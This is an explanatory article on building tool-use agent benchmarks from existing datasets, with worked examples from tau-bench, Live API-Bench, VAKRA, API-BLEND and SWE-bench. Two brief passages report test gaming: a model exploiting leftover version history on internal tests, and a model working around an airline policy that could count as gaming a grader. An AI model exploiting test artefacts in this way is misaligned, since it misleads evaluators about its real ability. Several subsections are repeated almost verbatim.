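# Generating tests for AI agents from existing datasets: methods, quality control and inherited bias

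## What is a tool-use test case, and why make it from existing data?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results before choosing the next step. A tool is a program function or an API (an interface through which one program uses another), such as a flight search. A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool with particular arguments. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office tasks, and they want to know how often an agent gets things right before deploying it. To measure this, developers run the agent on a benchmark, a scored collection of test cases.

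People wrote most of the early agent benchmarks by hand. Programs and language models now produce many test cases, either by converting older datasets or by writing new requests around existing tools. A generation pipeline is the sequence of automatic and human steps that turns these datasets or tools into test cases.

### The parts of a test case

The table uses a flight change as an example. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around a fictitious shop and a fictitious airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The tools in the table come from that airline, but the passenger and prices are invented for this example.

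| Part | In the flight-change example |
| --- | --- |
| Request | "Move my Tuesday flight from Boston to Denver to Thursday. Take the cheapest direct flight in the same cabin and charge the card on my profile." |
| Tools | `get_user_details`, `get_reservation_details`, `search_direct_flight`, `update_reservation_flights` |
| Starting state | A database with the passenger's Tuesday reservation, one stored card, and two direct Thursday flights at $180 and $240 |
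| Reference call sequence | Look up the passenger and the reservation, search Thursday's direct flights, update the reservation with the $180 flight and the stored card |
| Reference answer | The reservation shows the $180 Thursday flight on that card, and nothing else in the database has changed |
| Grader | A program that compares the final database with the reference answer and returns pass or fail |

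Only the last call in the sequence changes anything. It takes a reservation number, a cabin, a list of flights and a payment method, according to the tool descriptions in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), so the agent has to establish all four before making the call. In τ-bench, the agent must also follow the airline's written policy, and a second language model plays the passenger, who may reveal the details only when asked. A task scores 1 if the final database matches the reference and the agent told the passenger everything it should have, and 0 otherwise.

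*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) defines the same structure more compactly. A task consists of a query q, an initial state s₀, a set of tools A and an expected outcome o*. The grader gives the agent's run a verdict y, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and an expert who reads the full record of the run gives a verdict h. The grader's verdict is a false negative if y = 0 and h = 1, and a false positive if y = 1 and h = 0. The task definition omits a reference call sequence, which a benchmark that grades only outcomes does not need.

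### How a fault in each part misleads the score

If the request does not specify how to pay, the simulated passenger may name one card in one run and a different card in the next. The database then ends up different, and the same competent agent passes one run and fails the other. Yao and colleagues dealt with this by writing an instruction, running an agent on it, reading the record and tightening the wording until they were satisfied that only one outcome was possible. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* proposes a rule of thumb for the same problem, which is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a run.

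Faulty tools usually lower scores. If the flight search times out or rejects further calls, the agent fails for reasons unrelated to its ability. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend that the test software detect such interruptions and stop the evaluation.

A bad starting state can make a test impossible or too easy. If Thursday's flights are missing from the database, no agent can complete the task. An agent that does nothing can pass if changes from an earlier run are still in place, because the passenger already holds the Thursday flight. Leftover data can also help in less obvious ways. Anthropic observed its model Claude gaining an advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by previous attempts.

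A grader that accepts only the reference call sequence can fail a correct run, such as one where the agent searches for flights before it looks up the reservation. Grading the outcome reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the test's author still has to decide in advance which outcome is right. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A passenger wanted to change the flights on a basic economy booking, which the airline's policy forbids, and the reference outcome was a refusal. The policy does allow a change of cabin, so the model upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flights. The grader marked the run as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution legitimate but concedes that in other settings a clever way around a constraint would count as gaming the test. Whether this is a false negative therefore depends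 on what one thinks the airline meant by its rule.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. In another τ²-bench task, which Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, a passenger asks to cancel two reservations and wants to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two that remain cost $402 and $306, so the agent reports $708. The reference answer is $1,628, which includes flights the passenger had just asked to cancel. The agent fails the task even though it makes every expected change to the database.

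The grader can also be wrong, either rejecting good work or passing bad work. Anthropic gives an example of the first from a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, where the reference answer is 96.124991… and the program marks 96.12 as an error. The second can happen when the agent should refuse a request, for example because a ticket is non-refundable. The correct final database is then the unchanged one, so an agent that returns an empty response passes, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own scoring can give full marks to an agent that changes an order without asking the customer to confirm, even though the policy requires it. Some benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the agent, to assess things that a database comparison cannot capture. An LLM judge handles free text better, but it may give a different verdict on a second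 run.

### Two families of pipeline

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) divides pipelines by what they start from. Some convert a dataset that already contains questions and answers, as Live API-Bench does when it turns questions about databases into tool-use tasks. Others start from a collection of tools and have a language model write requests that those tools could satisfy. ToolBench was built this way from thousands of web APIs.

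In practice, the two approaches differ in which rows of the table above the pipeline has to fill in. A conversion pipeline begins with the request and the reference answer, and often with the data behind them. It has to invent the tools and work out a call sequence that leads to the known answer. If the sequence leads to a different answer, the mismatch is a warning that the conversion went wrong. A pipeline that begins with tools has to produce the request, the call sequence and the answer, quite possibly all with the same model, so there is no independent answer to compare with. However, its designers can ask for any kind of task they want, while a converter is limited to what the source contains.

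Some pipelines don't fit clearly into either category. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes an "authoring agent" that turns each source into a goal a user of the software might have. The agent must then build a working solution and a program that checks it before the task is accepted into the benchmark. Sources also don't have to be questions and answers. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) mentions a benchmark whose builders reconstructed test environments from records of agents working in real products.

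### Reasons for automating

Most developers use existing data mainly because writing tests by hand is expensive. Yao and colleagues designed the databases, tools and policies by hand and ended up with 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline, deliberately choosing quality over quantity. For a test set in a pharmaceutical company, Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, hired two experts with more than ten years of industry experience each and got eight tasks. Annotators for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, had to learn unfamiliar software from tutorials and manuals before they could write anything; interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were too expensive to do at scale. Tests in scientific fields are also expensive to write, and *AutoSciBench* (2026) adds that this makes it hard to keep them up to date as agents improve.

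*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,040 test environments for $80 in model fees, but those fees are only part of the price of a trustworthy benchmark. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and simulated bodies, argues that automation often moves the expense from writing tasks to validating them, diagnosing failures and maintaining releases. The OSWorld 2.0 team tried model-written proposals but kept them only as a source of ideas, because the input files were unrealistic, the workflows strung together unrelated operations, and some designs overlooked alternative solutions in ways an agent could exploit.

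Apart from cost, real APIs and usage records are often unavailable. Elder and colleagues note that companies' APIs are proprietary and hard to share, so outsiders cannot repeat a test that depends on them. New tools built around a public database can replace them. Usage logs raise privacy problems. An airline's records of flight changes would make excellent test material, but they contain customers' names, itineraries and payment details. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) gives privacy as one reason why practitioners replace real records with synthetic ones. Another is that there may be too few records, especially before the agent launches. Even a large log may contain hardly any of the unusual requests a developer most wants to test.

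Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest observed score. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. It measures the loss of separation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A gap of 0.4 standard errors gives an index of about 0.85, which indicates heavy saturation, while a gap of 2 gives about 0.02.

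The usual response to a saturated benchmark is to make harder tasks, which a pipeline can do faster than a team of experts. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argues that this is not always the right response. According to Hu, much of the saturation comes from scoring each run only as pass or fail, and graded credit on the existing tasks would separate the models again. Where that is true, making new tasks is more work than changing the scoring. Graded credit doesn't help a developer who has no tasks to begin with.

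### Terms for judging generated tests

A test case is valid if an agent can solve it as stated and its reference answer is right. Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity from outcome validity. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity requires that the grader's verdict reflects whether the agent solved the task.

Fidelity is how closely generated test cases resemble the real data they represent. Measuring it requires some real data for comparison, whereas developers can check validity using the generated cases alone. Diversity is how much the test cases differ from one another. A thousand requests to change a flight that vary only in the date could all be valid, and could resemble an airline's busiest queue, without being diverse. Fidelity and diversity can also conflict. A developer who deliberately adds rare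 and awkward requests makes the test cases more diverse but less like the real mix.

An inherited error is a mistake in the source dataset that carries over into the generated test case, such as a wrong fare total that becomes the reference answer. A coverage gap is a kind of task that the benchmark lacks because the source or the conversion left it out. For example, if every question in the source asks for a fact about a reservation, a straightforward conversion will contain no task in which the agent has to change a reservation. Self-bias is the advantage a model gains on tests that it generated or graded.

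### Comparing two rankings

Many users of a benchmark care less about the scores than about the order of the models, so they need to know whether a generated test ranks models in the same order as a test that people wrote. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Wang and colleagues use it to compare agents' rankings on real and synthetic data.

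Take four models with made-up scores, in percent:

| Model | Human-written test | Rank | Generated test | Rank | Difference in rank (d) | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 72 | 1 | 88 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 65 | 2 | 80 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 51 | 3 | 83 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 61 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For n models without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. If the generated test had reversed the order, the differences would have been −3, −1, 1 and 3, their squares would have added up to 20, and ρ would have been 1 − 120/60 = −1.

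The coefficient depends only on the models' ranking, so it doesn't reflect that every model scores much higher on the generated test, model C by 32 points. Any single swap of neighbours gives the same 0.8, although a swap of A and B would matter much more to a buyer choosing the best model. With only four models, 0.8 is also weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orderings, one matches perfectly and three differ by a single swap of neighbours, so a random ordering reaches 0.8 or higher one time in six.

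In SLOT, `filter_data` takes the condition, such as `equal_to` or `greater_than`, as an argument, while SEL has a separate tool for each condition. SEL also has a separate retrieval tool for every column in the merged table, so returning three columns takes three calls instead of one.

| Part of the SQL query | SLOT | SEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join scores to schools | Done by the test software in advance | Done by the test software in advance |
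| `Magnet` equals 1 | `filter_data` with the magnet column, `equal_to` and 1 | `select_data_equal_to` with the magnet column and 1 |
| More than 500 test takers | `filter_data` with the test-taker column, `greater_than` and 500 | `select_data_greater_than` with the test-taker column and 500 |
| Return the school names | `retrieve_data` with the name column | A "get" tool for the name column |

The model therefore has fewer arguments to fill in but many more tools to read through.

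### REST: one endpoint for each question

The REST version replaces the whole sequence with one call to a web endpoint, an address that accepts parameters and returns data. For the magnet-school question, the endpoint could take a minimum number of test takers and return the matching magnet schools. The agent would only need to call it with the value 500.

Writing more than a thousand endpoints by hand would take a long time, so the team used a pipeline built around language models:

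## How is a database question set turned into tool-use tests?

Live API-Bench takes questions that people wrote about databases and adds tools that can answer them. A team at IBM released it in 2025, and Elder and colleagues published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The team converted one source dataset in three ways, so the benchmark gives some idea of how much a score depends on the conversion rather than on the model.

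### BIRD and the magnet-school question

The source dataset is BIRD, a public collection from 2023 that tests whether a model can translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Crowd workers wrote the questions, and each comes with a SQL query that produces the answer. Live API-Bench uses BIRD's development set, which has 1,534 questions about 11 databases on subjects such as California schools, Formula 1 and toxicology. On average, each of these databases has 7 tables, 73 columns and 358,000 rows.

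One question asks which schools with more than 500 SAT test takers are magnet schools (public schools with a specialised curriculum) or offer a magnet programme. With the table names written out, its SQL query is:

```
SELECT schools.School
FROM satscores JOIN schools ON satscores.cds = schools.CDSCode
WHERE schools.Magnet = 1 AND satscores.NumTstTakr > 500
```

The query joins a table of test scores to a table of school details by matching their school codes. It then keeps the rows that meet both conditions and returns the schools' names.

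Such a dataset suits conversion because running the query gives the reference answer, and a program can break the query into the steps that lead to it. Many BIRD entries also include a written hint, in this case that `Magnet = 1` marks a magnet school. Elder and colleagues give the model the question and the tool descriptions but not the hint, so the model has to work out the coding from the column's description. That could matter quite a lot for some questions, such as one about "exclusively virtual" schools, which the database marks with the letter F.

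### SLOT: seven general tools

In the version called SLOT, the model gets seven general tools and has to fill in their arguments, or slots. The tools filter, sort, group, aggregate, transform and retrieve data, and select unique values. The designers modelled them on commercial analytics products such as Tableau and Google Analytics.

This conversion needs no language model. The Python library Sqlglot parses the SQL query into a syntax tree, with a branch for each part of the query. The pipeline then translates the parts into calls in a fixed order: joins, conditions, grouping, sorting, columns to return, and aggregation. For the magnet-school question, it produces two calls to `filter_data` and one to `retrieve_data`.

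The test software performs any joins before the model starts and gives the model a single merged table, because the models of the time struggled even without joins. This reveals part of the solution, since the software takes the join from the reference query and the model therefore starts with exactly the tables that the answer requires. An analyst in a company would first have to find those tables.

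The model never handles the table directly. Each call except the final retrieval saves its result to a file and returns the file's location, and the next call refers to that result by a label.

### SEL: one tool for each choice

SEL, the selection version, turns choices between argument values into choices between tools. In SLOT, `filter_data` takes the condition as an argument, such as `equal_to` or `greater_than`, while SEL has a separate tool for each condition. SEL also has a separate retrieval tool for every column in the merged table, so returning three columns takes three calls instead of one.

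| Part of the SQL query | SLOT | SEL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join scores to schools | The test software does this in advance | The test software does this in advance |
| `Magnet` equals 1 | `filter_data` with the magnet column, `equal_to` and 1 | `select_data_equal_to` with the magnet column and 1 |
| More than 500 test takers | `filter_data` with the test-taker column, `greater_than` and 500 | `select_data_greater_than` with the test-taker column and 500 |
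| Return the school names | `retrieve_data` with the name column | A "get" tool for the name column |

The model therefore has fewer arguments to fill in but many more tools to read through.

### REST: one endpoint for each question

The REST version replaces the whole sequence with one call to a web endpoint, an address that accepts parameters and returns data. For the magnet-school question, the endpoint could take a minimum number of test takers and return the matching magnet schools. The agent would call it with the value 500.

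Writing more than a thousand endpoints by hand would take a long time, so the team built a pipeline around language models:

1. Mistral-Large receives the questions and SQL queries and writes the server code. Its prompt asks for parameters based on the conditions in the query and for endpoints that also work with other values.
2. A deduplication step merges endpoints that do the same thing, such as `getEmployees` and `getAllEmployees`.
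3. The software runs each endpoint and collects its output.
4. An LLM judge, Mixtral 8x22B, compares the output with the result of the original SQL query. If they don't match, the pipeline tries again a couple of times and then discards the case.

The endpoints in the sample code that Elder and colleagues print are mostly wrappers around the reference solution. They contain the original SQL query almost word for word, sometimes with a parameter in place of a value such as the county name.

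### The rule for keeping a case

All three versions keep a case only if the tool calls return the same result as the original SQL query. If D is the database, q the SQL query and c the reference call sequence, the condition is

result(c, D) = result(q, D),

ignoring differences in formatting. This is a strong check by the standards of generated tests, since the answer on the right-hand side doesn't depend on the conversion. If the converter drops a condition or picks the wrong column, the results will usually differ and the case disappears.

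The check assumes that the SQL query is right, which in BIRD it sometimes isn't. It also compares results on only one database, where two different procedures can agree by coincidence. For example, one BIRD question is about the highest share of pupils eligible for free meals at any school in Alameda County. The answer is 1.0, meaning that every pupil at some school is eligible. Since a share shouldn't exceed 1, an endpoint that ignored the county and searched all of California would also return 1.0, and the case would pass the check.

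The rule also doesn't test whether the tool's description is accurate. The endpoint for the Alameda question has the description "Get free meal count ratio for a given county", but it returns only the highest ratio in the county because it keeps the original SQL's sorting and one-row limit. An agent relying on the description cannot tell that this tool answers a question about the highest ratio. It may choose the tool anyway for lack of a better one, but a careful agent could reasonably reject it.

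In the REST version, the comparison is also looser than the rule suggests, because the judge's prompt allows the right answer to appear within a longer response. Some tolerance is necessary, since an endpoint returns labelled data where the SQL query returns a bare value. But this tolerance could let through an endpoint that returns the right school along with several wrong ones.

### How many questions survive

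| Version | Test cases | Share of 1,534 questions | Tools in total | Tools available per question | Reference calls per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLOT | 665 | 43% | 7 | 7 | 2.7 |
| SEL | 651 | 42% | 1,256 | 49 | 2.9 |
| REST | 1,257 | 82% | 1,250 | 125 | 1 |

SLOT and SEL lose more than half of the questions, partly because the translation from syntax tree to tools leaves out nested queries and some other constructions. REST largely avoids this problem because an endpoint can run the original query, however complicated it is. REST's higher yield is therefore not a sign of a better conversion. Both sides of the equality check run nearly the same SQL, so their results are less likely to differ.

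The three versions contain 2,573 cases in total, but they draw on the same 1,534 questions, so the smaller number is the better measure of how many different questions the benchmark covers.

### Results from 2025

Elder and colleagues tested ten models in direct mode and four of them in agent mode as well. In direct mode, the model writes all its calls at once, without seeing any results. In agent mode, it follows ReAct, in which it reasons, makes one call, reads the result and decides what to do next, for up to ten rounds. The completion rate is the share of questions on which the model reaches the reference answer.

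| Version | Best direct result | Best agent result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SLOT | 7% (DeepSeek-V3) | 15% (GPT-4o) |
| SEL | 16% (Qwen2.5-72B) | 17% (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| REST | 47% (Qwen2.5-72B) | 50% (GPT-4o) |

These models are long out of date, so their scores are useful mainly for comparing the REST, SLOT and SEL versions. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, completed 42% of the REST questions directly and none of the SLOT or SEL questions.

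One of the harder questions, which asks for a footballer's defensive work rate on 22 February 2013, shows why working step by step can help. Entries in the date column contain more than the date, so an exact match finds nothing, and the reference sequence first cuts each entry to ten characters. The column's description doesn't mention the extra text. An agent can discover it by looking at the data, but a model in direct mode can succeed only by luck, perhaps by choosing `contains` instead of `equal_to`.

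The team also ran two experiments to find out what the agents relied on. In one, they replaced all tool and argument names with placeholders such as `func_12` and `ARG_1`. Completion fell by about 3% on REST but to nearly zero on SLOT and SEL. Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool descriptions, which are specific in REST and generic in the other two versions. Mismatched argument names may also have contributed. The SLOT sorting tool's description refers to one of its arguments as `key_name`, and if that wording stayed the same, it no longer matched any argument the agent could see.

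The other experiment reduced the set of REST endpoints, always keeping the right one and choosing the rest at random. For the largest database, this cut the choice from 156 endpoints to 15. With 90% of the endpoints removed, GPT-4o's completion rate rose from 50% to 71%. So the long tool list accounted for a good part of the failures, but the best agent still failed on 29% of the questions with only a dozen or so tools to consider. Some of these failures must come from wrong arguments or from misreading the output. Others could come from flaws in the benchmark, like the misleading description of the Alameda endpoint, and the experiment can't separate the agent's errors from the benchmark's.

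### What the low scores measured

Some models answered far more questions correctly when Elder and colleagues gave them direct access to the database and asked them to write SQL instead of using the tools. On the SLOT questions, Llama 3.3 70B got 45% right with SQL and 0% with the tools, DeepSeek-V3 40% and 7%, and GPT-4o 39% and 3%. They did better with SQL even though they had to do the joins themselves. The models often understood the question and the data well enough, but couldn't express the same steps through these particular tools.

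In most direct-mode failures on SLOT, the model did not produce tool calls in the required format, which was fixed JSON (a common text format for structured data) with labels linking each call to earlier results. Elder and colleagues assign each failure to the first category that applies, and formatting comes first on their list, so a response with broken formatting and the wrong tools counts only as a formatting failure. Fixing the format would therefore have made some of these runs succeed, but probably not all of them.

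Formatting affected the REST scores too. GPT-4o tended to answer the question in prose instead of calling a tool, and DeepSeek-V3 surrounded its calls with reasoning that the parser couldn't handle. Elder and colleagues consider it fair to penalise this, as software can't execute a call it can't parse, though they accept that better prompts and worked examples might have helped. The penalty makes sense for testing whether a model works in a given piece of software, but less so for comparing how well models plan, since a small change to the prompt or parser could change their ranking.

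The agent results are also easy to misread. According to the error analysis, GPT-4o got "stuck" on 54% of SLOT questions. A run counts as stuck if it fails and includes at least two calls in a row to the same tool. But the reference solution to the magnet-school question also calls `filter_data` twice in a row, as does any SLOT solution with two conditions. An agent that filtered correctly and then retrieved the wrong column would therefore count as stuck.

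On REST, the comparison with SQL mostly goes the other way. Qwen2.5-72B answered 47% of questions correctly with the endpoints and 27% by writing SQL, as one would expect if the endpoints already contain the solution. There are 1,250 endpoints for 1,257 questions, and some take no arguments. One of these returns the mailing street of the school with the most pupils eligible for free or reduced-price meals, which is useful for only one question in BIRD. The agent's job is then to match a question to a tool that a model wrote after reading that question. Real systems do have narrow, ready-made reports, so this skill isn't pointless to test, but it is much narrower than the phrase "answers database questions with tools" implies.

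### VAKRA, the successor

Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on Live API-Bench, extended the pipeline in *VAKRA* to more than 8,000 APIs in 62 domains. They also added document search, questions that combine several endpoints, and written rules about which sources the agent may use. The code repository for IBM's *VAKRA* divides the benchmark into four capabilities.

| Capability | What the agent has to do | Test questions | Average reference calls |
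| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API chaining | Combine general tools, as in SLOT (9 tools) and SEL (26 tools) | 1,946 | 3.9 (SLOT), 4.1 (SEL) |
| Tool selection | Pick one endpoint from about 116, as in REST | 1,597 | 1.0 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Use the output of one endpoint as input for the next | 869 | 2.0 |
| Multi-source reasoning with policies | Combine endpoints with document search, sometimes under a rule about permitted sources | 644 | 1.3 |

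In VAKRA's test set, the typical multi-hop question needs two calls and the longest needs five, although IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* describes multi-hop tasks with three to seven dependent calls. Most questions in the multi-source group need only one call.

#### Building the multi-hop questions

The pipeline makes longer questions by joining shorter ones, a method from earlier work on reading comprehension. It first extracts named entities from the BIRD questions and links them to entries in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. It then connects two endpoints when the output of one can be the input of the other. By following these connections, it forms chains of one call (with 10% probability), two calls (60%) or three calls (30%). A language model then merges the questions along each chain into one.

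Suppose the answer to one BIRD question is the name of a school district, and another question asks for the zip codes of charter schools in that district. The merged question would ask for the zip codes without naming the district. The agent has to find the district first and pass its name to the second endpoint.

The pipeline adds documents by fetching Wikipedia passages about the same entities and having Mistral-Large write questions that need both a passage and an API endpoint. Another model removes documents that could answer an API question and discards document questions that the APIs could answer. This separation prevents an agent from skipping a step. It also makes the test tidier than most companies' data, where the same fact often appears in a database and several documents, sometimes with different values.

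The equality rule can confirm that each endpoint reproduces its own SQL query, but it can't check the merged questions, because BIRD has no query for them and a language model wrote their wording. Naik and colleagues therefore had people check a sample. They drew 60 questions from each of the two multi-hop groups, spread evenly over 12 clusters of domains. Three annotators rated every question from 1 to 4 on faithfulness, logical consistency, answer leakage, sufficiency of context and consistency of entities across sources. A question counted as high quality if its average rating was above 3.

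By that standard, 87% of the multi-hop questions and 96% of the multi-source questions passed, and the annotators agreed 77% and 90% of the time, respectively. The samples are small. With 60 questions, a result of 87% is compatible with a true share between about 76% and 93%, so between about 60 and 210 of the 869 multi-hop questions would fall below the threshold. The threshold is also lenient. A question that gives away its answer is a bad test question, but one with the lowest possible rating for answer leakage and perfect ratings on the other four criteria averages 3.4 and passes.

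#### Grading

VAKRA's grader reruns the agent's tool calls and checks whether the responses contain all the information that the reference calls return. An agent can therefore pass this check with different calls from the reference. If the comparison is inconclusive, an LLM judge decides. For runs that pass, the judge then assesses whether the final answer is correct and whether the tool responses support it. Finally, a program checks that the agent used no forbidden source. The judge is GPT-OSS-120B, which is also one of the models under test.

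The leaderboard for IBM Research's *VAKRA* gives the four capabilities equal weight:

score = ¼ × [c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂ + c₃/n₃ + (2m + s)/(2M + S)]

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the numbers of correct answers in the first three capabilities, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of questions. In the fourth, the agent correctly answers m of the M questions that need both APIs and documents, and s of the S questions that need only one. Questions that need both count double. Because the groups differ in size, one multi-hop question affects the overall score more than twice as much as one API-chaining question.

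#### Scores in August 2026

Naik and colleagues ran every model as the same simple ReAct agent. Stronger models have come out since, but these are the completion rates they published, in percent:

| Model | Overall | Tool selection | SLOT | SEL | Multi-source | Multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 26.0 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | – | – | 18.4 | 43.4 |
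| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.7 | 60.3 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 16.7 | 36.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9 | 49.5 | 38.4 | 35.3 | 17.3 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.4 | 47.5 | 39.3 | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.7 |
| Granite-4h-small | 29.1 | 50.0 | 26.1 | 28.1 | 12.4 | 26.2 |

They tested Claude Opus 4.7 on only part of the benchmark because of the cost.

GPT-5.5 scored 50% on SLOT in VAKRA, while GPT-4o scored 15% in Live API-Bench. Models have improved, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge from these scores because VAKRA uses other questions, two more general tools and a different grader. The conversion determines whether the main difficulty is getting the argument values right, as in SLOT, or choosing the tools, as in SEL. On SLOT, GPT-5.5 chose the right tools for 86.6% of questions, also had the right argument values for 64.1%, and gave a correct and supported answer for 50.0%. On SEL, it chose the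 right tools for only 60.7% but then made few mistakes with the arguments.

The conversion also affects how models compare. GLM-5.1 leads the much smaller Granite-4h-small by 13 points on SLOT but trails it by 2.5 points on tool selection. With 1,597 questions, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 1.8 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the loss of a 13-point lead is too large to be. A developer choosing between these two models would reach a different conclusion depending on which version of the test they ran.

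Longer chains are harder for every model, and all except GPT-5.5 lose more than half their accuracy as the number of steps grows. The lowest scores come from questions where a policy forbids the source that holds the answer, so the agent should recognise that it can't answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 2.4% on these, GPT-5.5 scored 4.9%, and the highest score was 17.1%. The published percentages all fit a group of 82 questions, which would make 2.4% two correct answers and 4.9% four. The models clearly did badly on these questions, but the group is far too small to rank them.

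## How are dialogues, code repositories and work files turned into agent tasks?

Databases are convenient to convert into agent tasks because running the original query gives the answer to the new task. Few other kinds of data come with such a query, but developers have also made agent tasks from labelled conversations, the public histories of software projects and ordinary work files. Each of these sources contains only some parts of a test case, so the pipeline has to generate the rest.

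| Part of the test case | Labelled dialogue | Merged code change | Work files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The user's words, or a model's paraphrase of the labels | The original bug report or feature request | A model writes it |
| Tools | Function names from the labels, with no working code | Usually a command line | A command line |
| Starting state | None | The code just before the fix | A folder of files from the web |
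| Reference solution | The labelled calls | The developers' own fix | None |
| Grader | A comparison with the labelled calls | The tests that came with the fix | A checklist for an LLM judge |

### Labelled dialogues become call sequences

Older voice assistants and booking systems learned from sentences that people had labelled by hand with intents and slots. An intent is what the user wants, such as a weather forecast, and a slot is a detail, such as the city. Intents resemble function names and slots resemble arguments. *API-BLEND* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) used this resemblance to turn five labelled datasets into sequences of API calls.

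Take the invented sentence "Play some jazz and tell me the weather in Boston." Two of the sources contain sentences like this, which earlier researchers had made by joining up to three simple requests with words such as "and". The labels list both intents and mark "jazz" and "Boston" as slots, but they don't record which slot belongs to which intent. The conversion recovers this in four steps:

1. It splits the sentence back into the original requests, so that each has one intent.
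2. It reads the word-by-word labels, which mark where each slot begins and ends, and collects the slot names and values.
3. It writes each request as a call, here `PlayMusic(genre="jazz")` and `GetWeather(city="Boston")`.
4. It joins the requests again and lists their calls in the same order.

This needs no language model, so any mistakes come from the labels or from the rules that convert them. An example from another dataset, TOPv2, shows how the rules can cause a mistake. Basu and colleagues convert "Remind me to email Joy about the details with the new client tonight" into two calls, `SEND_MESSAGE` and `CREATE_REMINDER`. The user only asked for a reminder, so sending the email would be wrong, yet an assistant that set only the reminder would miss half of the reference. The labels describe everything the sentence mentions, and the conversion treats them as a list of things to do.

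Two other sources contain whole conversations between a user and an assistant, with the API calls attached. The pipeline ignores the conversation and starts from the calls. A language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, rewrites each call as a sentence, and the pipeline joins the sentences into one request. It then removes examples whose text doesn't match the calls. Basu and colleagues chose not to summarise the conversations because they also contain the results of the calls, which made the summaries noisy. This discards the user's own words, along with any corrections and any questions from the assistant. Because the filter keeps only requests that contain every argument, the agent never needs to ask for missing information, such as a date.

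The five converted datasets have 11,618 test examples. More than half come from TOPv2 and need only 1.2 calls on average, while the others need about two. Basu and colleagues grade the calls in two ways. The F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's calls that are in the reference and R is the share of the reference calls that the model produced. It ignores order, so they also report the longest common subsequence, the longest series of calls that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is search, book, pay and the model writes search, pay, book, F1 is a perfect 1 but the common subsequence has only two of the three calls.

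*Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) lists API-BLEND's tools as simulated and impossible to call. API-BLEND therefore has no execution check like Live API-Bench's to catch bad conversions, and the agent never has to react to a result. It measures how well a model translates a request into calls, which is only the first part of an agent's job.

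### Merged code changes become repair tasks

Software projects keep records that are much better suited to making agent tasks. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, users describe bugs and missing features in "issues". A developer proposes a change in a "pull request", often with tests that check it, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into tasks in which an agent has to resolve the issue.

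One issue report for Django, a Python framework for websites, described login code that queries the database even when there is no username. The developers fixed this with two lines that make the login code stop early if the username or password is missing. In the converted task, the issue text is the request and Django's code just before the fix is the starting state. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests. A suitable test would count the database queries during a login attempt without a username, so it would fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

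The pipeline has three stages:

1. Collect about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. Keep those that the maintainers merged, that resolve an issue and that change the project's test files.
3. Add the new tests to the old code and run them, then add the fix and run them again. Keep the task if at least one test goes from failing to passing, and discard it if the installation or the run breaks.

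The pipeline keeps only 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the pull requests. It requires each task to have at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it. An agent resolves the task if its edited code passes all of these tests, as well as every test that passes both before and after the fix. This second group checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else. About 60% of tasks have only one test in the first group, so whether the agent is judged to have fixed the issue often depends on that one test.

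This procedure shows that doing nothing fails and that the developers' fix passes. It runs no other solutions, so it can't show that other correct ones would pass.

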